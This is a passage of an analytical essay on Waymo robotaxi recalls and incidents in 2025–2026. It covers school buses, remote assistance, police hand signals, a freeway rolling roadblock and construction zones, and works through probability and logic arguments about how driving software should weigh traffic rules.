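Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The affected cars "were stopped or stopping" for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. They then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The cause was a rule that Waymo's software should avoid impeding what the company calls priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and so should drive on.

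This rule wasn't new. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, it began to wrongly classify cars waiting for school buses as blocking them.

In these cases the software had detected the bus and its signals, since the car was already yielding to them. It also had the right rule and applied it to the right car. The error was in the fourth of the five questions, what the sign overrides and what overrides it. The duty to keep out of a bus's way makes sense when the bus is trying to pull out, but it should not override the duty to wait for children.

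This required two faults. The software wrongly predicted that the bus needed the car to move, and its priorities allowed that prediction to override the duty to stay stopped. A bus driver who puts out the stop arm wants traffic to wait, and the software apparently gave too little weight to that evidence of the driver's intentions.

Waymo says its remedy changes the software's priorities, so that moving out of the way no longer ranks above "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus with active signals. An engineer can write down this kind of precedence explicitly, as in the rules for dark traffic lights. The report also lists other improvements around school buses, but no correction to the predictions. If the software still wrongly determines that the car is blocking somebody, the same error could occur wherever a different rule requires the car to wait.

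Real conflicts of this sort also occur, as when an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus. The word "appropriately" may allow for such a case, though the report doesn't discuss it.

### Half of the incidents

Waymo's explanation covers fewer incidents than most news reports suggest. The recall report links 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Austin and Atlanta had together counted 25 incidents by 20 November. Some of the other incidents may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, but the Atlanta cases go back to May, three months before the faulty release. According to Waymo's chronology, its engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that cars had already been passing buses less often before the increase.

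In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that the explanation doesn't match the videos. In many of them the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, and cars that do stop and then go generally don't move aside for the bus. He adds that a bus can't leave until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so there is no reason to make way for it.

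The last point describes the defect well but isn't evidence against Waymo's account, since the company also says the cars shouldn't have moved. The cars that never slowed are a better objection, because "stopping" could loosely describe a car that has begun to brake, but not one that drives past at a constant speed. Those cars must have missed the signals, misjudged what the signals required, or had some other fault that the recall report doesn't describe.

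Even for the cars that stopped first, the videos alone can't show why they then drove on. A car that mistook the bus's octagon for an ordinary stop sign would also stop and then go, as Hafezizadeh's remark suggests. That would be an error about the fifth question, how long the sign applies. Only Waymo's internal records can distinguish it from the error the company reported.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suspects a deeper cause, though he presents the idea as speculation. A stop sign on a bus, or in a crossing guard's hand, means something different from one on a post, and he expects systems that learn to drive end to end to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. The recall report is compatible with this, because the defect came from a change to predictions rather than a mistake in a traffic rule. But the report doesn't explain how the software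 makes these predictions.

### An answer from Michigan

The best-documented incident happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order recalls, published its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March.

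It was a clear, dry morning. The road has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with nothing dividing the two sides. A westbound bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

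The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

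This failure differed from the one in the recall. The vehicle stopped, stayed where it was and requested help, then left after a human wrongly reported that the reason for stopping didn't exist. The software hadn't determined that the vehicle was blocking anybody. The update could therefore have worked exactly as Waymo described and still not have prevented this violation.

The car's prompt was about the facts, not what the law required or whether the car could go. The software presumably already had the rule about school buses and needed only a fact to apply it. But the prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant that either was false. Neither should have been in much doubt, since it was daylight and two octagonal signs were extended from the bus.

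The NTSB is still investigating, and nobody has yet established why the agent got it wrong. A still image or choppy video might have shown the flashing lights only while they were off. The agent might also have seen four vehicles drive past and concluded that there was nothing to stop for.

Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo about this risk in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. Waymo had until 20 January to reply. According to School Bus Fleet, a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

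### How much a "No" should count

The software seems to have treated the agent's answer as settling the matter. It could instead have treated it as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the car put the probability of active signals at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, before it asked. If agents give the wrong answer one time in twenty, a "No" multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053:

4 × 0.053 ≈ 0.21

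That leaves about a 17% chance that the signals are active. If mistakes are as harmful here as assumed earlier for the man in the stop-sign T-shirt, the car should wait whenever the chance is above 1%. A "No" would bring it below 1% only if agents were wrong less often than about once in 400 answers.

The calculation is also too favourable to the agent, because it assumes that the car and the human make independent mistakes, when both look at pictures from the same cameras. If the lights happen to be dark in those pictures, the human is likely to make the same mistake as the software, so asking the human helps little.

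The car could have asked the remote human again, or waited for the bus to move before acting on the "No", since a school bus usually finishes loading within a minute or two. A car that never accepted a "No" would have no use for a remote human, and it would wait indefinitely behind any parked bus whose lights appeared to be on. In San Francisco, cars that waited too long blocked whole junctions.

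The other drivers were no better guide than the agent. Five passed the bus, and the NTSB mentions no vehicle except the Waymo that stopped for it. A learner that inferred rules only from what drivers did would have concluded from this scene that there was no rule to obey. The Waymo evidently didn't copy the first three drivers, since it stayed put as they passed. The driver behind it may have copied the Waymo, taking a cautious robot's departure as a sign that the way was clear.

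### What happened after the update

The violations continued after 17 November, though apparently less often. Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. Early that month, Hafezizadeh lent the company a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for about four hours of tests. FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

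In the video from 19 December, the car slows but doesn't stop completely while an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The article also reports that children were visible in seven of the 22 recordings the district had by then.

Waymo said in January that its performance had improved materially since the update. In a November letter, the district had put the rate at 1.5 violations a week, as reported in Quartz's *waymo has a school bus problem*. After the update there were five violations in roughly six school weeks, excluding holidays. If the rate were still 1.5 a week, five or fewer violations in six weeks would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The drop is encouraging, but these figures don't establish that the underlying rate fell.

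Education Week (2026) reported that the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. The investigation covers another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the board later added a violation from 25 March, again while a bus was loading children.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA says in its summary that most of the incidents it identified happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. It will also investigate what caused these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and could lead NHTSA to demand another recall. As of 19 November,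 the query was still open and NHTSA had published no findings.

A majority of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't quite prove the fix failed, because the period before it was short and the one after it was almost a year. If there were 30 incidents in 13 school weeks before the fix and 40 in 35 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved.

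NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin and keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. But if NHTSA counted all of the roughly 25 cases that the two districts had reported by 20 November, there must have been at least about as many again since then for most to have come after the fix. Only seven of the dated violations from Austin came after the fix, so the rest must come from elsewhere, perhaps from Waymo's own records, which NHTSA had demanded.

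Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If that is true, it's the best evidence so far that something has changed. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Even at a quarter of the autumn 2025 rate, Waymo's cars would have committed seven or eight violations in Austin in that time, and the probability of none would be less than one in a thousand.

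Still, a citation requires a camera or a witness. In the first event in Waymo's chronology, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. This led to no citation, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring. Citations could also fall because the cars now encounter fewer school buses, which would make children safer but would not show that the software had learned the rule. NHTSA can check both possibilities because in December 2025 it asked Waymo for every incident the company knew of and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

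### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo has repeatedly answered criticism by comparing its cars with human drivers. When it announced the recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He added that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

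NPR notes that independent analyses agree that Waymo's cars are safer overall, which gives the pedestrian figure some outside support. But the pedestrian figure covers all kinds of driving, and stopped school buses are a tiny part of that. A car could be excellent at avoiding pedestrians and still illegally pass every school bus that has its stop arm extended.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers at school buses requires each group's rate of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered. Waymo can count its own encounters but hasn't given the figure in these statements. Its wording had also weakened by January, when a spokesperson said only that the company was "invested in demonstrating" performance that exceeds that of human-driven vehicles, which Koopman notes is a claim of investment and not of a result.

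Koopman makes his own estimate from the number of vehicles. The district issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, and the area has about 700,000 residents with roughly two cars per household, so about 1% of local drivers were cited. Waymo received 24 citations for about 200 cars in Austin, a rate of 12% per car. He concludes that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car and so meets more buses. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. That is about 650 miles per car if the fleet has 3,067 cars (the number in the recall), or 1,000 if it has 2,000 (NHTSA's estimate in October 2025). An ordinary American car covers about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage reduces the tenfold gap to between twofold and fourfold.

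The result is still unfavourable to Waymo, and it could be worse, because School Transportation News presents the 7,000 as a yearly figure, while Waymo collected its 24 in about five months. But 19 of the 24 came before the district's November letter, so they are weak evidence about the updated software. The public figures don't support Peña's claim, but they aren't good enough to refute it for the cars on the road today.

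Koopman also argues that people are easier to teach. The district's police say that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester weren't cited again, whereas Waymo kept getting citations. But citations are rare, so this is weak evidence that drivers learned. If only about 1% of drivers are caught at all, nearly everyone caught once will avoid a second citation, even without learning anything. The fall in violations from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to about 7,000 is better evidence that the cameras deter people.

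A Waymo fleet also acquires and corrects faults differently from a city full of drivers. The faulty release reached most of the cars within weeks and made them all err in the same way. The update then reached every car in 12 days, faster than a city's drivers could be retrained. It therefore makes some sense to treat the fleet as a single driver, as Koopman does when he says that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. But the fleet drives as far as hundreds of people do, so a simple count of its tickets exaggerates how badly it drives.

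Koopman's other count is wrong. He says Waymo failed three times, with the original software, the first fix and the recall. According to the recall report, the recall's remedy was the first fix, so there were two failures. His stronger point is that a fix Waymo had validated did not stop the violations.

### Nobody was hurt

The recall report states that the defect caused no collisions and that the pedestrian sensors kept working while the cars drove past the buses. Koopman replies that the law requires drivers to stop, and that avoiding a collision by luck doesn't satisfy it. A human driver, Koopman adds, couldn't contest a ticket by pointing out that no child had been hit.

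The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of low risk, because Austin and Atlanta had reported only 30 passes between them by mid-January. If each pass had a probability r of hitting somebody, the probability of no collision in 30 passes would be (1 − r)³⁰, which is still 5% when r is 9.5%. The true risk was surely far lower than that, since the cars brake for people they detect. But a child can step out from behind a bus with very little warning, and the rule exists because drivers' reactions aren't enough in that case.

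The district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. A reader of Koopman's newsletter argued for carrying on, because cars that are much safer overall may be worth having even if they are worse in a few rare situations. If Waymo's figures are right, a pause of eight hours a day would have put some of its passengers into cars with human drivers, who injure pedestrians more often.

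That is a fair objection to the district's demand, but not to Koopman's narrower proposal. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each situation, and to avoid situations it can't yet handle. Waymo could have kept its cars away from scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, put safety drivers in the cars that had to pass them, or had its cars treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. According to Koopman, the Austin district has had an app that tracks its buses since 2016, so Waymo could have located them without relying on its cameras or on someone in Michigan.

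## Police hand signals, roadblocks and traffic cones

A police officer directing traffic can't hold a stop signal for as long as drivers have to wait, the way a school bus holds out its stop arm. She stops one street, turns to wave on the other, and expects the first drivers to stay where they are while her back is turned. On 8 May 2026, a driverless Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, lost sight of the officer, and then moved into a collision.

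AutoSpies gives the fullest account of recall 26E087, which Waymo later filed over this crash. Cross traffic briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo sent to the regulator in May, very probably about the same collision, though the public copy does not show the day. The collision happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m., at 8 miles per hour. An officer had directed the other driver into the junction, and the Waymo slowed to yield, but too late. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed a tow.

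The crash report doesn't mention that an officer had stopped the Waymo. It says that the car "came to a stop and, after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", which is how a driver treats an ordinary stop sign. On that evidence alone, the car might not have interpreted the officer's signal correctly. According to the recall filing, however, the car recognised the signal and obeyed it. Its mistake was about how long the order held, the fifth of the five questions.

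Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall on 19 November, partly because it had been discussing manual traffic control with NHTSA. Waymo has said publicly that the update is meant to improve how its cars respond to commands from police and other emergency staff, but it has not publicly explained how the update works.

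### A command outlasts the gesture

The simplest rule for an officer's signal would be

G(v → ¬e)

where v means that the car sees an officer signalling it to stop, e means that the car is in the junction, and G again means "at every moment". A car that follows this rule behaves well until a lorry passes between it and the officer. Then v is false, and the rule no longer forbids anything.

A better rule uses the operator W ("until, if that ever happens") from the formula for dark traffic lights:

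G(h → (¬e W r))

In this formula, h means that an officer signals the car's lane to stop, and r means that an officer releases the lane or that the police have stopped directing traffic. The car needs its cameras to detect h and r, but its duty lasts from h until r, regardless of what it can see in between.

In 1986, Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published the event calculus, a general method for working out which facts hold at a given time. In its basic form, a fact holds at time t if an earlier event started it and no event since has ended it. An engineer using this method has to list the events that end an officer's order, and should not include the officer going out of view.

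To apply the rule, the car has to store what the officer ordered, which lanes the order was for, who gave it and what would end it. The lanes matter because the next gesture may be for somebody else. For example, an officer waving on the cross street makes a "go" signal in full view of the drivers she has just stopped. The identity of the officer who gave the order also matters, though a colleague may end it.

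Storing the order together with the officer's position is risky because many tracking programs delete an object after a set number of frames without a detection. At 10 frames a second and a limit of 30 frames, the program deletes its record of an officer who spends more than three seconds behind a lorry, along with any order stored in it. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether something like this happened in Austin.

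A stored order can become out of date, of course, because the officer may release the lane while the car can't see her. Suppose that officers change direction every T seconds on average, at random moments. The probability that the officer has released the car during t hidden seconds is then

1 − exp(−t / T)

With T = 30, this is about 10% after three seconds and 86% after a minute. The car should therefore assume the order still holds after a brief obstruction, but after a long one it should look for other evidence, such as whether the cars beside it have started to move.

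The clear junction was poor evidence that the officer had signalled the waiting traffic to go. Before an officer lets a new stream of traffic go, she stops the old one and waits for the junction to empty. Drivers should therefore expect to see an empty junction while they are still being told to wait. Entering it then is especially dangerous because somebody else is about to get the signal to go.

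The opposite mistake is to keep obeying an order after it has ended. If the officers drive away while a bus blocks the view, a car that waits for a release will wait forever, and San Francisco's power cut showed how much trouble stationary robotaxis can cause. That is why r includes the end of police control, which is harder to recognise than a wave because the car has to notice that the officers are gone.

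### What the hands mean, and to whom

China's traffic police have eight standard signals, including one for slowing down and one for pulling over, and engineers can train an ordinary classifier to recognise a fixed set like this. American officers' signals vary more, and pedestrians improvise their gestures.

Vision-language models did badly on this wider range of gestures when Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested them in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025). The researchers made two sets of videos, one with actors and one from real traffic, covering gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "hail". Without special training for the task, the models classified the gestures with F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that used experts' descriptions. Newer models may do much better, but the baseline's score suggests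 that the gestures are hard to classify even from a good description.

The same arm movement can have several uses, which is part of the difficulty. A raised arm can stop a car, hail a taxi or greet a friend across the road, and a robotaxi will encounter all of these. The meaning of a gesture can also differ between countries, as the study of offensive gestures showed.

Even a perfect gesture classifier would not identify whom a gesture is for. An officer may hold up one palm to the cars on her left while she beckons to those on her right. A car has to work out which hand is meant for it from her position and where she is looking. VLMs have had trouble with similar problems, such as recognising that a view from behind home plate was the umpire's and not the batter's.

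### Who is waving?

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person who waves a robotaxi through a red light isn't a police officer. An officer's wave overrides the light, but the same gesture from a bystander doesn't. In the formula "X counts as Y in C", the movement is X, and whether it counts as an order (Y) depends on who makes it and in what role (C).

California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a peace officer's signals when the officer is in uniform and carrying out duties under the code. A uniform is therefore good evidence of authority, and software can learn to detect uniforms. But an actor on a film set may also wear a police uniform. Firefighters, crossing guards and road workers may direct traffic too, and they dress differently from the police and from each other.

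How sure the car has to be depends on what the person wants. As with the stop-sign T-shirt, the costs of the two possible mistakes set a threshold. If the gesture means "go" and the light is red, let D be the cost of going when the person is a bystander, and B the cost of staying put when the person is an officer. The car should go only if the probability that the person has the authority to direct traffic is above

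D / (B + D)

If D is 99 times B, the car should go only when it estimates a probability above 99% that the person is an officer. For a signal to stop, the harms of the two mistakes are roughly reversed, so the car should obey even if that probability is small. The car could therefore be right to obey the same person in the half-hidden jacket when she raises her palm but not when she beckons.

B and D also change with the situation. If the car is standing in front of a fire engine, B is much larger. If B equals D, the car should move whenever it is more than 50% sure. A drawback of this policy is that anybody can stop a robotaxi by raising a hand, as Jason Carr could with his T-shirt. The alternative is to ignore some people who are warning the car of a real danger.

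A car can also use clues that are harder to fake than a jacket. The person in the road is more likely to be an officer if a patrol car is flashing its lights near the junction or a line of drivers is obeying her. Police could also tell robotaxi companies where they are directing traffic. This would not help in the first minutes of an unplanned scene, when the car would still have to judge by what it sees.

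### Waves that bind nobody

Ordinary road users also signal to one another, usually to be polite. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and never to assume a flash is an invitation to proceed. Many British drivers still flash as an invitation. This is a convention in Lewis's sense that works most of the time, but no one has to accept the invitation.

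The sociologist Barry Brown and his colleagues studied how self-driving cars handle such exchanges, concentrating on how road users yield to each other. Choi, in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*, describes their analysis of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed in Waymo and Tesla cars. The researchers presented the results at a conference in April 2023.

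In one video, a family of four stands by a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but then the car starts to move too, and they jump back onto the sidewalk while the person in the back seat shouts an apology.

The parents' wave permitted the car to enter but didn't oblige it to. In deontic logic, this permission is written P enter(x), while the obligation an officer creates by beckoning is written O enter(x). The parents could give up only their own turn, so if a cyclist had been crossing behind them, the car would still have had to wait for her.

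So stopping was allowed, though slightly rude, but starting again was dangerous. By waiting for 11 seconds, the car had in effect declined the offer, and the family reasonably took the wait as an offer in return. A courtesy wave expires within a few seconds if nobody accepts it, and a person can withdraw it by stepping off the kerb. A car that held to a wave as firmly as to an officer's order would make the opposite mistake to the one in Austin.

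In another video, a self-driving car at a junction had the right of way but let five other cars go first. According to Brown, it did not recognise that the others were slowing down to let it pass. Slowing down is an even less distinct signal than a wave, because drivers also do it for reasons unrelated to other road users. A driver who brakes early and gently, then keeps rolling when they could have stopped, may be giving way or looking for a house number. People tell the two apart largely by timing, so a single frame gives a classifier little evidence of which is happening.

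The videos can't show how common such errors were, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, and awkward encounters make better videos. The videos also predate Tesla's change to a single end-to-end network and several generations of Waymo's software. Brown's general point, that people rely on social cues they hardly notice using, doesn't depend on the software version.

### A roadblock that moves

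On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished its update for hand signals, one of its cars tried to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a "traffic break", also called a rolling roadblock. As Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can work on the road.

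The officers wanted to clear debris. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes a video in which the Waymo speeds past stopped traffic and tries to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that it also drove briefly onto the shoulder. The Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back, and that the agency had no communication with the company about the incident.

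Hogan was confused when he first drove into a traffic break, because he had never heard of one. He slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car anyway, because an officer who swerves across the road with his lights on presumably doesn't want anyone to pass him. Hogan worked out what the officer wanted without knowing the convention, which is how Grice thought an improvised gesture could be understood. A driver who can do this doesn't need a training example of a traffic break.

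The zigzagging patrol cars were a signal, like the wave of Grice's policeman, and the Waymo didn't respond to it as the officers intended. The incident ended when the officers in effect stood in the car's way, like Grice's other policeman, who stands in the road. The car stopped as it would have for any other obstacle.

Nobody has published an explanation of what the software did. It may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, or it may have recognised them and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. The car used its turn signal, which is consistent with ordinary overtaking but doesn't show which of these happened. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of The Verge said that the car failed to detect some of an officer's hand motions, but the Highway Patrol's account, as reported by Freedom Bunker, mentions only the patrol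 cars.

### A line of cones

John Searle describes a tribe that builds a wall around its territory, too high for people to climb. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but if everyone still treats the stones as a boundary, they do the wall's job. Traffic cones also work because drivers treat them as a boundary. A car could knock one over without much damage, and the gaps are wide. Along a closed lane, US federal guidance allows up to two feet between cones for every mile per hour of the speed limit, or 130 feet on a 65-mile-per-hour freeway. Software that only looks for free space will find room to drive between them.

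Waymo's cars drove through such gaps in the spring of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of incidents:

| | Phoenix | San Francisco Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 and 19 April | 18 May |
| Incidents | 6 | 7 cars |
| What the cars did | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
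| Waymo's explanation | The cars did not recognise the signs | Wrong priority "and/or" failure to recognise the zone |

The Phoenix incidents were failures of recognition, the first of the five questions. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A simplified calculation shows why the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose that staying in the lane brings a probability q of hitting some hazard, at a cost of H. Let p be the probability that the software gives to the next lane being closed, and K the cost it assigns to entering a closed lane. The car moves over if

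q × H > p × K

Let q × H be 1. If K is 100 but the software puts p at 0.005, the right side is 0.5 and the car drives between the cones because it has failed to recognise the closure. If the software is 99% sure of the closure but K is only 0.5, the right side is again about 0.5 and the car still drives through. The two drives could look identical on video. Waymo can check its internal records, but a single incident may involve errors in both p and K.

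Priority is also a matter of degree. A driver may have to cross a line of cones to avoid a crash, so a rule that cones override everything would be wrong. In the school-bus recall, by comparison, the cars had no good reason to make way for the bus.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger on one drive in May. He said his Waymo sped up into the construction zone as lanes merged and other cars moved "all over the place", and police chased it. He could see construction signs and lights. The merging cars would fit Waymo's explanation about other hazards, but a passenger can't tell what the software was reacting to.

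Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, the company promised only unspecified software improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the amended version of 2 July, the update improves the recognition of construction zones, raises their priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and what remote staff can do if a car enters a zone.

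Information about planned closures helps when a car misses a ramp sign. But road crews finish early or late, so if a ramp was due to reopen at five in the morning and the cones are still there at half past, the car should treat the ramp as closed.

Remote assistance is less useful on a freeway than at a school bus, because the car can't simply stop and wait for a reply. Hawkins points to delay as a major problem at 70 miles per hour. At that speed a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels more than 300 metres during a ten-second exchange. Slowing down when in doubt gives remote staff more time, but driving slowly on a freeway is also hazardous.

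### Back in the closed lanes

All the cars that could drive without a human had the update by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* that passengers could take freeway rides again a month later. The service started in Phoenix.

Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes over 40 days, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to Rivers. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the attempt to pass the roadblock came the next day.

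The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". On Interstate 280 the police were clearing debris, and there may have been nothing that the software would have taken for a construction zone. If so, the improvement would not have applied to the roadblock, even if it worked as Waymo designed it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November, for both passenger service and testing. It used rules from April that let it restrict part of a company's operations. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesperson says that the cars pose an "imminent hazard" because they have repeatedly entered zones where people are working. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo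 robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV added that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets "to evaluate our performance", which the DMV had not required. Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets, and it still tests on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

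As with the school buses, neither the lack of injuries nor the low overall rate of serious crashes Waymo claims shows how safe its cars are in this situation. Cones keep cars away from people on foot who are concentrating on their work.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes, number 26E086, along with the hand-signal recall. Both recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In its public explanation of the closed-lane defect, Waymo refers to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it, but does not attribute the defect to recognition or priority. The June update was meant to improve both, so it is unclear whether the new incidents happened because Waymo had not improved one or both enough or because it had missed a different cause.

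Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a company spokesperson calling the two recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology. The description is fair for the hand-signal recall, which followed one crash and came with a finished update. It is less convincing for the closed-lane recall, because Waymo had already recalled its cars over a very similar fault five months earlier.

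Hawkins said on 23 November that Waymo had already updated its fleet to address the problems behind the freeway ban, and might be back sooner than expected. He seems to have treated the two recalls as one, because the finished update was for hand signals. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. The ban has no end date, and before lifting it, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.
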